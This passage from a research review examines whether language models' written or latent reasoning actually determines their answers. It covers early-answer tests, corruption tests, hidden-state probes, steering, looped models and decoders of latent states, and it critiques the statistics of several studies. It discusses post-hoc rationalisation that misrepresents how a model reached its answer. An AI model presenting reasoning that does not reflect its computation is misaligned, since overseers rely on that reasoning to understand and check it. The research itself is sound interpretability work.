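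A single reasoning trace can contain both steps that affect the answer and steps that don't. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examined which answer a smaller GPT-OSS model favoured at each step of its reasoning on competition mathematics problems. In many traces, the model favoured other answers before a certain step. After that step, it almost always favoured its final answer, and the remaining steps seemed to have no causal influence on that answer. Averaging over the whole trace would hide this change.

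### How difficulty and language affect early answers

Mathematics shows a similar contrast to the one between recall questions and hard science questions. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three models at regular intervals in 11 languages, using 250 school-level word problems (MGSM) and much harder problems from a US mathematics competition (AIME). They scored early answers for correctness, not for agreement with the model's own final answer, so a model that settled early on a wrong answer would get no credit.

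Let a(r) be the accuracy when the model sees a fraction r of its reasoning. The area under this curve is large if the model can answer correctly early on. But the model may simply have written the answer already, so Liu and colleagues also measured g(r), the share of correct early answers for which the right number already appeared in the visible text. Their latent reasoning score gives less weight to those cases:

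∫ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr, for r from 0 to 1

These are the results for the largest model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning:

| Language | MGSM: area under accuracy curve | MGSM: latent reasoning score | AIME: area under accuracy curve | AIME: latent reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
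| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Difficulty mattered more than language. The model was often right on school problems in English before the answer appeared in its reasoning, but this almost never happened on competition problems in any language.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models depend more on written reasoning in languages with little training data, such as Swahili. The scores alone can't establish this. If a model is less accurate in Swahili even with its complete reasoning, the whole curve and the area under it will be lower. Dividing each area by the final accuracy would make the comparison fairer.

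Some of the early answers probably came from memory rather than from computation, either in writing or in the model's hidden states. Liu and colleagues took problems that the models had solved without reasoning and changed one number in each. Without reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave the old answer at least once in ten tries on 32% of the edited English problems. With reasoning, it did so on 20%. About a tenth of the edits did not change the correct answer, so these figures somewhat overstate memorisation.

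A fourth model, Nemotron-32B, had the highest area under the curve of any model on English school problems, at 0.88, but its latent reasoning score was only 0.11. It often wrote the correct answer in about the first fifth of its reasoning and then went on checking, so its early answers could be right because it copied what it had already written.

### Copying the stated answer

Copying is a bigger problem in corruption tests, in which researchers put errors into finished reasoning and measure how much accuracy falls. Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that in many of these tests, the most damaging errors are those in the sentence that states the answer, so the tests don't show where the model does its most important work.

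Garcia first checked whether models settle on an answer early as they write. Two Qwen 2.5 models worked through 200 GSM8K problems, and Garcia stopped them after each step to ask for the answer:

| Model | No steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Complete reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |

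Accuracy rose gradually, so these models needed most of their written steps. How many steps are needed depends on the model as well as the task. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model solved 30% of a set of GSM8K problems from the question alone.

Garcia then gave the models finished solutions in which every step was correct but the last line stated a wrong answer. The 3B model gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, and the 7B model did so every time. When the 3B model read its own solutions with the last line altered, it followed the wrong answer 69% of the time. When the steps were faulty but the last line was correct, the 3B model gave the right answer 95% of the time.

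These models' reasoning affected their answers while they were writing it, but had little effect when they read it back. A corruption test measures only the effect of reading it back. When Garcia corrupted the last third of each solution, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the beginning or the middle did no damage. This drop doesn't show that the last steps contain the crucial computation, because the last third also contained the line "The answer is X". With that line removed, the same corruption lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, and errors in the middle did slightly more harm than errors at the end.

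The 7B result is harder to interpret because removing the answer line more than halved the model's accuracy even on uncorrupted solutions. Garcia therefore compared only the 76 problems that the model solved in both formats. On those problems, corrupting the end of the solution lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and by 11 points without it. Copying also became rarer in larger models, and the 32B model followed the wrong last line 1% of the time.

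Garcia presents the 3B experiment as a rerun of a test by Lanham and colleagues, but they, unlike Garcia, had the model rewrite all the reasoning after the inserted mistake, including any statement of the answer. Garcia's criticism applies most directly to tests that leave the original ending in place or corrupt it separately. For those, Garcia recommends checking how well the model does from the question alone, recording where the answer appears, and corrupting every part of the reasoning in turn.

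Early answering has a milder version of the same problem. Lanham and colleagues mention that their model almost always stated its final answer in the last steps of its reasoning, so high agreement near the end of the curve may come from copying that answer. Agreement near the beginning, before any answer has appeared, is more informative.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning begins

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) examines hidden states from just before the model starts to write, rather than the text itself. It covers five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes/no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, a conclusion follows from its premises, an action is socially acceptable, or a statement about sports is plausible.

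Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the hidden state at the colon. Using 500 training questions, they separately averaged the hidden states that preceded a final "yes" and those that preceded a final "no". The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of hidden states. To predict the answer to a new question, they measured how closely its hidden state pointed in that direction.

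They scored these probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the range across the five models:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 73.1–87.4% | 67.2–87.8% | 0.988–1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 78.6–89.8% | 81.2–88.6% | 0.993–0.998 |
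| Sports | 66.4–79.6% | 74.2–89.0% | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logic | 62.4–78.4% | 62.2–89.6% | 0.688–0.878 |

At least for anachronisms, the probe detected more than the correct answer, because it also predicted Qwen 2.5 1.5B's mistakes. The model was right on only 67.2% of those questions, so a probe that detected only the correct answer could have scored at most about 0.84. The actual score was 0.988.

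Cox and colleagues point out that the probes did worst on logic, where reasoning helped most, and suggest that the models worked out those answers as they wrote. The results for individual models don't fit this explanation very well. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning on the logic task, more than any other model, yet its answers were the easiest to predict (0.878). Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the hardest to predict (0.688). A low probe score may sometimes mean only that a model's answers were erratic.

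To test whether this direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the hidden states as the model wrote, a technique called steering. They pushed towards "no" on questions that the model had correctly answered "yes", and towards "yes" on the others. As a baseline, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to the probe's.

Pushing along the probe's direction flipped more answers than pushing along random directions for every model and task. Random pushes also flipped many answers, often levelling off at about 50%, as expected from a model reduced to guessing. The probe's advantage was clearest in the two largest models.

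Steering also changed the reasoning. In one case, a model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to be implausible, but after steering it called the sentence plausible and wrote that Messi is a basketball player. A language-model judge classified the reasoning behind a random sample of 200 flipped answers. It found false premises that supported the new answer in about 24%, true premises with a conclusion that didn't follow in 20%, and false premises with a conclusion that didn't follow in 54%. The size of the last group suggests that steering often just made the reasoning worse.

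Steering therefore adds evidence that the direction can influence the answer. It doesn't establish that the answer was settled before the model wrote its reasoning, because Cox and colleagues steered at every token, including those that state the answer. The steering may have directly made the model more likely to write "yes". The researchers acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final sentence.

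The results were also weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. The probes did worse on everything except anachronisms, and steering flipped barely more answers than random pushes did.

### An early leaning can shape the reasoning

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe something between reasoning that produces the answer and reasoning that follows it. They measured a model's prior belief by the probabilities it gave each option when it answered directly, and counted the belief as strong if most of the probability was on one option. They then separately examined the reasoning the model wrote and how it used that reasoning to answer.

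The most detailed analysis was of Mistral-7B on everyday-knowledge questions. When the model strongly favoured one option before reasoning, it wrote shorter reasoning, spent more of it explaining that option, and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the others. The reasoning was also more likely to arrive at that option, including when the option was wrong. Reasoning slightly lowered Mistral's accuracy on these questions, from 71.1% to 69.0%. On AQuA's algebra problems, where direct answers were close to guesses, reasoning raised the accuracy of all three models in the study, in one case from 24.4% to 52.8%.

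These are correlations, and some questions may invite both a confident answer and a short explanation. But if Wan and colleagues are right, early answering can miss a real effect of the reasoning. The model's early leaning influences what it writes, which then leads it back to the same answer. The early and final answers agree, even though the model reached the final one through its reasoning.

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) studied a question on which this kind of leaning is very strong. A person wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. Letting it reason at length hardly helped. Most of the apparent improvement in Jo's first trial came from runs that hit a length limit before giving an answer.

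Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Just before Qwen first recommended an option, the oracle's answer was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 4 of 23 decisive readings (17%) from unrelated text. The samples are small, and the method is sensitive to how the question is worded. When the hidden states included the word "walk" itself, the oracle identified it in 11 of 16 runs if Jo asked it to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 if Jo asked what answer the model would give.

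Despite the paper's title, the clearest readings come from just before the recommendation, when the model may already have written a lot of reasoning. At the start of the reply, the oracle reported "walk" in 6 of the 16 runs that ended with that answer, and the increase from there to the recommendation wasn't statistically significant. The oracle also reported "walk" in five of the six runs in which Qwen went on to recommend driving, so the model seems to have favored walking before it recommended driving.

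### Does the same answer mean rationalisation?

Some measures treat an unchanged answer as unfaithfulness by definition. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version of Lanham and colleagues' test that replaces all of the reasoning with three dots. The reasoning scores 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't.

As with the percentage in the loan example, this test scores faithful reasoning too low on easy questions, because a model can solve them both directly and in writing. Asked for 7 × 8, a model may produce 56 directly and also get it by writing out 7 × 4 = 28 and doubling it. If it uses the written result, the reasoning is faithful but still scores 0, because removing the reasoning only tests whether the model needed it. Lanham and colleagues themselves say that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful.

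Early probe readings also don't prove that an answer is settled, partly because a probe may detect the next word instead of a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined hidden states from just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate. In 96.6% of cases, their probe identified the candidate the model was about to mention. A probe of the same design, trained to identify the final answer from the same hidden states, was right 22.1% of the time, with chance at 18.6%. The final answer became easy to detect only when the model was about to write it.

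Han and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions. A probe with access to all the reasoning so far detected the final answer much better than the next candidate. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result.

The timing of a probe matters for the same reason. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that can choose not to act. Probes at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.68, little better than predicting the decision from the text alone. At the end, the AUC was 0.976, but the reasoning may have stated the decision by then, so this result can't show that the model had decided earlier.

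Repeating the early-answer test also can't show that the answer was already settled. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that several matching early answers from one piece of reasoning are not independent, since each comes from a longer portion of the same text. Matching answers show that the answer has stayed the same so far, but the model may still find an error in the next paragraph.

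The best evidence that a predictable answer can still change comes from another experiment by Cox and colleagues. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. On the anachronism questions, where probes could predict the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed between 2% and 14% of the models' answers. Replacing it with similar reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer changed between 52% and 78%. The models didn't need the reasoning to reach most of these answers, but it could still change them.

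## Do latent reasoning models revise their answers as they compute?

Researchers can interrupt latent reasoning, as they do written reasoning, by making the model answer before it has finished. An answer that never changes suggests that the model worked it out while processing the question, and that the latent states contributed little. In written reasoning, an unchanging answer can be a sign that the model wrote a justification after the fact, but this doesn't apply to latent states because they contain no text that a reader could mistake for the model's reasons.

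### Cutting latent reasoning short

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and of a Llama 3.2 model with about a billion parameters. Each model normally goes through six latent states before it answers. The researchers ended latent mode after zero to five states and compared each early answer with the one the model gave after all six.

They report two measures. The *first match* is the smallest number of latent states at which the model gives its eventual answer. The *stable match* is the smallest number from which its answer no longer changes. If a model's answers after zero to six states are 30, 40, 70, 40, 70, 70 and 70, the first match comes at two states (33% of the total) and the stable match at four (67%). The stable match is more informative on questions with two options, because a model that was only guessing would often give its eventual answer straight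 away.

The experiment used three datasets. GSM8k-Aug is an enlarged version of the GSM8K word problems. PrOntoQA gives the model rules about invented categories, such as "each vumpus is a brimpus," and asks whether a conclusion is true. ProsQA uses similar rules, but asks which of two categories something belongs to and includes more rules that don't help reach the answer. As a baseline, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models to write out their reasoning and removed whole steps from it.

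The table shows the average share of the reasoning that each model needed, with the first match before the slash and the stable match after it:

| Base model and dataset | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GSM8k-Aug | 98.1% / 99.3% | 54.4% / 69.0% | 44.2% / 53.6% |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 92.0% / 97.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.5% / 4.0% |
| GPT-2, PrOntoQA | 45.5% / 47.1% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.3% / 0.5% |
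| Llama 3.2, GSM8k-Aug | 89.3% / 90.6% | 19.5% / 22.5% | 30.9% / 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2, ProsQA | 71.1% / 74.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.7% |
| Llama 3.2, PrOntoQA | 54.6% / 54.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 0.7% |

On the logic tasks, the latent models almost always gave their final answer without any latent states, which leaves little room for revision. The highest average was for CODI with GPT-2 on ProsQA, which needed 4.0% of its latent states before its answer stopped changing. One latent state is 16.7% of the total, so at most about 24% of the questions needed any. Coconut's average was below 1% on both tasks. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it on the same tasks.

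On arithmetic, by contrast, Coconut with GPT-2 needed about four of its six states on average before its answer was stable. It first reached that answer almost a full state earlier, so it must sometimes have moved away from the answer and come back. A model is unlikely to reach a particular number by luck, so this is fairly good evidence that it revised its answers. With Llama 3.2, Coconut needed only a little over one state. Latent reasoning also helped it little, since it solved 35.7% of the problems, compared with 30.1% for a model trained to answer immediately.

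### Separating latent reasoning from its training

Hao and colleagues had argued that Coconut's latent states let it explore several lines of reasoning in parallel. Its accuracy seemed to support this. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication with GPT-2, Coconut scored 98.0% on ProsQA, compared with 76.0% for a model trained to answer immediately.

But Coconut had also learned from worked solutions, while the other model had seen only questions and answers. To remove this difference, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that could answer immediately, use latent states or write out their reasoning. Every model practised all three modes on the same data, and special tokens after the question told it which one to use. The table gives the accuracy of each mode, in the order immediate / latent / written:

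| Model | GSM8k-Aug | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4% / 22.1% / 41.3% | 100% / 100% / 100% | 94.2% / 94.2% / 88.2% |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 | 29.2% / 30.1% / 59.4% | 94.9% / 94.9% / 94.6% | 99.8% / 99.8% / 98.4% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8% / 33.7% / 37.2% | 94.5% / 94.8% / 94.4% | 79.8% / 80.0% / 72.6% |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 | 36.1% / 33.7% / 53.6% | 93.4% / 93.4% / 99.6% | 96.8% / 96.4% / 94.8% |

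On the logic tasks, the advantage of latent reasoning nearly disappeared. Training on worked solutions seems to have taught the models to solve these problems directly. The models may still do some kind of search, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge, but they can do it while processing the question.

In the same table, writing out the steps improved accuracy in only one of the eight logic comparisons, CODI with Llama 3.2 on PrOntoQA. So the models that always wrote out their reasoning may have needed so much of it because their training tied the answer to the steps, rather than because the problems required it.

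The control is less conclusive for arithmetic. Coconut with GPT-2 solved 33.1% of the problems when it learned only latent reasoning, but 22.1% in latent mode when it learned all three modes. Learning three modes at once may have stopped it from learning to use its latent states well. Results also vary between experiments of the same design. CODI with Llama 3.2 did 2.4 points worse with latent states than without them, but an earlier experiment that Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite found a gain of 4.9 points.

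Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to decode reasoning from latent states only on GSM8k-Aug, because text decoded from states that the model doesn't need wouldn't explain its answer.

### Changing answers in a looped model

The looped model Ouro seems to behave very differently. Zhu and colleagues gave the 1.4-billion-parameter version 1,000 pairs of questions from Quora and asked it whether the two questions in each pair had the same meaning. They chose this task because many pairs are ambiguous. For instance, the dataset counts a question about how to prepare for India's Union Public Service Commission as equivalent to one about how to prepare for civil service. They reasoned that a model that had settled on an answer in advance would keep it even on pairs like this.

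Ouro's answers changed between passes through its layers. Its answer after the second pass matched its answer after the third on 551 pairs (55.1%) and its answer after the fourth on only 361 (36.1%).

Zhu and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden states at each layer to predict the answer after a given pass. A probe at the end of a pass predicted that pass's answer well, but a probe at the end of the previous pass didn't predict it reliably. For comparison, they trained a probe on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary model that writes out its reasoning. This probe predicted the model's eventual answer with an AUC of 0.99, which they took to mean that the written reasoning had almost no effect on the answer.

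By their definition, a faithful process must be correct at each step, and changing an intermediate state must change the answer. They considered it impossible to alter Ouro's latent process in this way, so they looked for changes that occurred on their own. They concluded that a faithful process should produce disagreement between passes, because the model is updating its decision as it computes. Other researchers have since intervened on latent states, for example by replacing them with noise.

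The comparison with Qwen is uneven because Qwen's score measures whether written reasoning changes an answer, while Ouro's scores measure changes within the computation that produces a single word. Within one pass, Ouro's answer was about as predictable as that of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning. A fairer comparison would test whether written reasoning changes the answers of Ouro-Thinking, the version of Ouro trained to reason in text.

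### Could shifting labels explain the disagreement?

The second and fourth passes agree on 36.1% of the pairs, which is surprisingly low for a task with two possible answers. If the fourth pass's answers were chosen at random with equal probability, the two would agree on about half. Zhu and colleagues don't compare their rates with chance, so the calculations that follow are not theirs.

Let p be the share of yes answers after the second pass and q the share after the fourth. The formula for chance agreement, pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), can also take this form:

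1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

Chance agreement falls below 50% only if most answers are yes after one pass and no after the other. If 80% of the answers were yes after the second pass and 20% after the fourth, unrelated answers would agree 32% of the time. With shares of 76% and 24%, they would agree 36.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate Zhu and colleagues found.

The same result can therefore mean very different things depending on how often each pass answers yes. If both passes gave equal numbers of yes and no answers, Cohen's kappa would be about −0.28, meaning that the fourth pass tended to reverse the second pass's judgments of particular pairs. If yes answers instead fell from 80% to 20%, kappa would be about 0.06, and the second pass's answers would be almost no help in predicting which pairs ended up as a yes. A general drift from yes to no could produce this without any reconsideration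 of individual questions. Zhu and colleagues don't report the share of yes answers after each pass, which is needed to tell these cases apart.

Unusable outputs are another possible cause. If 40% of the outputs after the second pass were neither "yes" nor "no", and 60% of the rest matched the final answer, overall agreement would be 36%. This could happen only if the researchers took the model's most probable word as its answer, rather than comparing just the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

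Ouro's passes agree far more on other material. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that, on ordinary text, the most likely next word at the end of a pass matched the model's final choice 60% to 92% of the time. Chance agreement is much lower there than on a yes/no task, because the model chooses from its whole vocabulary. The Quora figure is unusual for the model, perhaps because the pairs are ambiguous or because of how Zhu and colleagues obtained the labels.

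That study also found that Ouro loses a concept at the boundary between two passes and then derives it again. This is another possible reason that probes perform poorly between passes, since a probe at the boundary might miss a decision that the next pass rebuilds unchanged.

Part of Zhu and colleagues' finding holds despite these objections. Some answers were still changing after the second pass, and even after the third. The answer differed between the second and third passes on 449 pairs and between the second and fourth on 639, so it must have changed between the third and fourth on at least 190. We still don't know whether the changes depended on the content of the questions.

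The disagreement also stops when Ouro runs for more than the four passes used in its training. Zhu and colleagues found that from the fourth pass on, each pass agreed with the next on nearly all of the 1,000 pairs. They suggest that the model never learned to reason for longer, and that its answers gradually settle. But agreement would also be close to 100% if the model had started giving almost every pair the same answer, and only the frequency of each answer could rule that out.

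### Do later passes usually change the prediction?

Early predictions from a looped model may be poor because the model hasn't finished reasoning, or because it never learned to predict well after so few passes. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested Ouro on 200 GSM8K problems without letting it write any reasoning. Accuracy was 6.5% after one pass, 20.0% after two, 22.5% after three and 23.0% after four. The same jump after the first pass appears on tests that involve no arithmetic, so the study suggests that part of it may come from a weak first prediction. The gain between the second and fourth passes was three points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 7.5, so it isn't clear that the later passes helped on these problems.

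Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) examined eight looped models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. For each generated token, they found the first pass after which the model's top choice never changed, which is the stable match for a single token. In six of the eight models, including all four versions of Ouro they tested, 76% to 89% of tokens were stable from the first pass.

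This doesn't contradict the Quora result. Most tokens in a text are easy to predict from the ones before them, and a model could predict those immediately while still revising its predictions for the few that determine the answer. But harder problems didn't lead to much more revision either. Between the easiest and hardest of five levels of mathematics problems, the number of times the top choice changed rose or fell by less than 0.08 per token. One would expect a bigger difference if the models used later passes to do more reasoning on difficult problems.

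Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, was an exception. It starts from random numbers and receives the prompt again on every pass, whereas Ouro receives it once. Only 33% of Huginn's tokens were stable after the first pass, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of its 16 passes. On arithmetic, its top choice changed 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers.

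Changes in the hidden states don't reliably indicate changes in the prediction. Olszowiec and colleagues counted a token's hidden state as settled if its last changes were less than a quarter the size of its first ones. In the base version of Ouro-1.4B, the hidden states settled for only 10% to 19% of tokens, even though most of the predictions were already fixed. Huginn's hidden states settled for nearly all tokens, but its predictions kept changing while the states were settling.

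Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, explain how scores can move a lot without changing the answer. Suppose option A leads B by two points and C by six. If later passes bring B one point closer and C five points closer, A is still the answer. The answer changes only if another option gains more on A than A's lead over it. A pass can also raise all the scores equally, which leaves their order unchanged.

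Luo and Yu treat agreement with the final answer separately from accuracy because a later pass can correct a wrong answer, change a right answer to a wrong one, or replace one wrong answer with another. All three count as disagreement, so a low agreement rate is weak evidence about whether the model is reasoning well.

Some harmful revisions may come from passes that go too far. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Direction, Wrong Step*, measured how strongly Ouro and Huginn favoured the correct answer before and after a pass. In every combination of model and task they tested, some passes started in a helpful direction but reduced support for the correct answer by the end. Applying only a quarter of each pass's update raised that support in 72% to 83% of the selected cases across four settings. Going too far can also change the model's answer even when the model has not detected an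 error in its earlier one.

Running too many passes can also make predictions worse. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six passes and checked how well it predicted the next token of the prompt, where the correct token is known. The base models did best after three or four passes, and Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on the mathematics prompts then fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. High agreement between answers after the fourth pass therefore doesn't mean that Ouro has reached its best prediction.

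### When agreement between layers suggests a correct answer

Ordinary models also build up a prediction gradually, as each layer adds to the work of the one before. In *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the output layer to the hidden states of every layer, and treated the result as that layer's answer. Their measure, internal consistency, is the share of earlier layers whose answer matches the last layer's. For a model with L layers, where ŷ^ℓ is the answer at layer ℓ, it is:

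(1 / (L − 1)) × Σ 1{ŷ^ℓ = ŷ^L}, for ℓ from 1 to L − 1

The term in braces is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. If 24 of the first 32 layers in a 33-layer model agreed with the last layer, the model would score 24/32, or 0.75.

Xie and colleagues tested four Llama 2 and Mistral models on true/false questions. They measured internal consistency at the point where the model gives its answer, after it has written its reasoning. Correct answers tended to score higher than wrong ones. In one PrOntoQA example, Mistral-7B reached the right answer through valid steps and scored 0.875. In another attempt at the same question, it invented a rule, reached the wrong answer and scored 0.656.

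The researchers used this pattern to improve majority voting. They sampled 40 pieces of reasoning for each question and gave more weight to answers with higher internal consistency. With chain-of-thought prompting, this raised average accuracy modestly, by 0.6 to 1.7 points over ordinary voting, depending on the model.

Xie and colleagues suggest that if a model's middle layers favour one answer and its final layers another, what it says may not faithfully reflect what it computed. Zhu and colleagues instead consider disagreement between passes a sign of faithful updating. Yet the two studies measure similar things, because four passes through Ouro's 24 layers are in effect 96 layers with repeated weights.

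Ouro's training rewarded good predictions after every pass, while nothing in the training of Llama or Mistral required their middle layers to produce answers. Ouro's early answers are therefore easier to treat as real predictions. But neither study shows that disagreement means what the study proposes. Two layers may disagree because the later one corrected a mistake, because it discarded a correct answer, or because the output layer can't properly decode the earlier one. Xie and colleagues' evidence is about whether answers are correct, and a model can be consistently right without using the reasoning it wrote.

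Their method includes a safeguard that would help with Ouro. They found that the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% on every PrOntoQA question, even though half the statements in the dataset were false. To correct for this, they counted an answer as true only if its probability of "True" was at or above the median for that layer. Each layer then gave about as many true answers as false ones, so chance agreement was about 50%. If Zhu and colleagues' 36.1% stayed about the same after this adjustment, shifting labels could no longer explain it.

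### Stability from one run to the next

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*, measured whether a model's hidden states stay the same when it works on a problem twice. They ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 GSM8K problems and calculated a stability score from the similarity of the hidden states in the two runs, with a penalty if the similarity varied between layers. Only 56 of the 305 correct answers (18.4%) reached 0.65, the threshold for stable computation, as did 44 wrong answers.

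These counts depend heavily on the threshold. The average score was 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so the threshold is close to the middle of the distribution, where a small change reclassifies many problems. The study's appendix gives different counts, with no stable answers, correct or incorrect.

Other figures in the study also conflict. It reports that similarity between runs was typically about 0.96, but with that average, the stability score would be at least about 0.88 even with the largest possible penalty. It also reports that a broader faithfulness score, which includes stability, correlated negatively with correctness. Yet that score averaged 0.79 for correct answers and 0.56 for wrong ones, which would make the correlation positive. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the conflict to the threshold, but a correlation calculated from the scores themselves doesn't involve a threshold.

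Even if the figures were consistent, the score would provide little evidence about revision, because it compares two runs rather than earlier and later answers within one run.

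## Does text read out of hidden states match the answer?

Early stopping shows whether latent states change an answer, but not what the states contain. To find out, researchers translate the states into text and check whether the text leads to the answer the model gave. A match is harder to interpret here than with written reasoning, which the model produces while answering, because the translation method can miss information in the states or add information that isn't there.

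### Two ways to translate a latent state

In the simpler method, vocabulary projection, researchers apply the model's own output layer to a latent state and look at the highest-scoring tokens. This requires no extra training, but it gives only single tokens, such as "30" or "plus", which researchers have to piece together.

The alternative is to train a decoder that turns latent states into whole sentences or equations, which are much easier to read. But a decoder learns from thousands of worked solutions, so it may fill a gap with whatever usually comes next.

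*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system of this kind called Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning (SELR), in which one model both reasons and decodes. The model takes in the question, produces a fixed number of latent states as Coconut does, and answers. In a separate run without the question, the same model gets only the latent states and an instruction to write out the reasoning they encode, so details specific to the problem have to come from those states.

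The training goals are to give the correct answer after latent reasoning and to decode the latent states into the worked solution from the training data. Neither goal involves comparing the decoded text with the model's own answer. The text and the answer will agree when both are right, but nothing in the training makes them agree when the model is wrong.

The main experiments use a model with 3 billion parameters that answers questions about images. As a baseline, Zhao and colleagues rebuilt Heima, an earlier system that reasons with three special tokens, which represent a summary of the question, a description of the image and the reasoning. Heima has a separate decoder for each token, and each decoder is more than twice the size of the model that answers. GPT-4o still rated SELR's decoded text as closer to the reference solutions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the reasoning scored about 3.4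 for SELR and 3.2 for Heima, and the image descriptions scored about 3.3 for SELR and 2.7 for Heima.

### What SELR's consistency score can show

Those ratings compare the decoded text with a reference solution, so they are not evidence of how the model reached its answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o score, from 0 to 1, how well the decoded text fitted the model's final answer. The single-stage version of SELR decodes the whole solution at once, while the multi-stage versions decode one latent state at a time and differ in how often they were trained on the later steps.

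| Version of SELR | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage | 0.448 | 0.491 | 0.262 |
| Multi-stage, equal practice | 0.468 | 0.512 | 0.272 |
| Multi-stage, more practice on later steps | 0.479 | 0.532 | 0.240 |

The gap between correct and wrong answers would appear even if the text and the answer were unrelated, though Zhao and colleagues take it as a sign that the text reflects genuine reasoning. Suppose the decoded text led to the right answer on half of all questions, whether or not the model answered them correctly. It would then match half of the model's correct answers, but would match a wrong answer only if it happened to contain the same mistake.

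A faithful translation should lead to the model's wrong answers about as often as to its correct ones, so the low score on wrong answers is evidence against faithfulness, or at least against the accuracy of the translation. Zhao and colleagues don't report the score for text decoded from a different question, which would be a useful baseline.

On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, single-stage SELR scored 0.2097 and Heima scored 0.1671. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to SELR's use of one model for both jobs. But SELR also answered more questions correctly (65.1% compared with 59.9%). If correct answers score about 0.23 higher than wrong ones, as they did in the first test, its higher accuracy would account for a bit more than a quarter of the difference. Both scores are very low. SELR's average on MathVista is below its average for wrong answers in the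 first test, so the decoded text seems to have had little to do with most of the answers.

Zhao and colleagues give an example of a mismatch from a version of SELR trained on arithmetic. The model had to work out how long a ship takes to return at 6 miles per hour after sailing out at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM. The decoded text correctly gives 3 hours for the trip out, 30 miles for the distance and 5 hours for the return, but the model answered 2. They accept that the text did not show how the model actually reached its answer, and that "self-explainable" should not be taken as a guarantee of transparency.

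### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a search that pieces together the tokens from vocabulary projection by working backwards from the answer. It takes the last step of a known solution and looks for the numbers used in that step among the ten most likely tokens at earlier positions. If one of those numbers is itself the result of an earlier step, the search then looks for the numbers used in that step. It succeeds only if it finds every step, with each step's inputs before its result.

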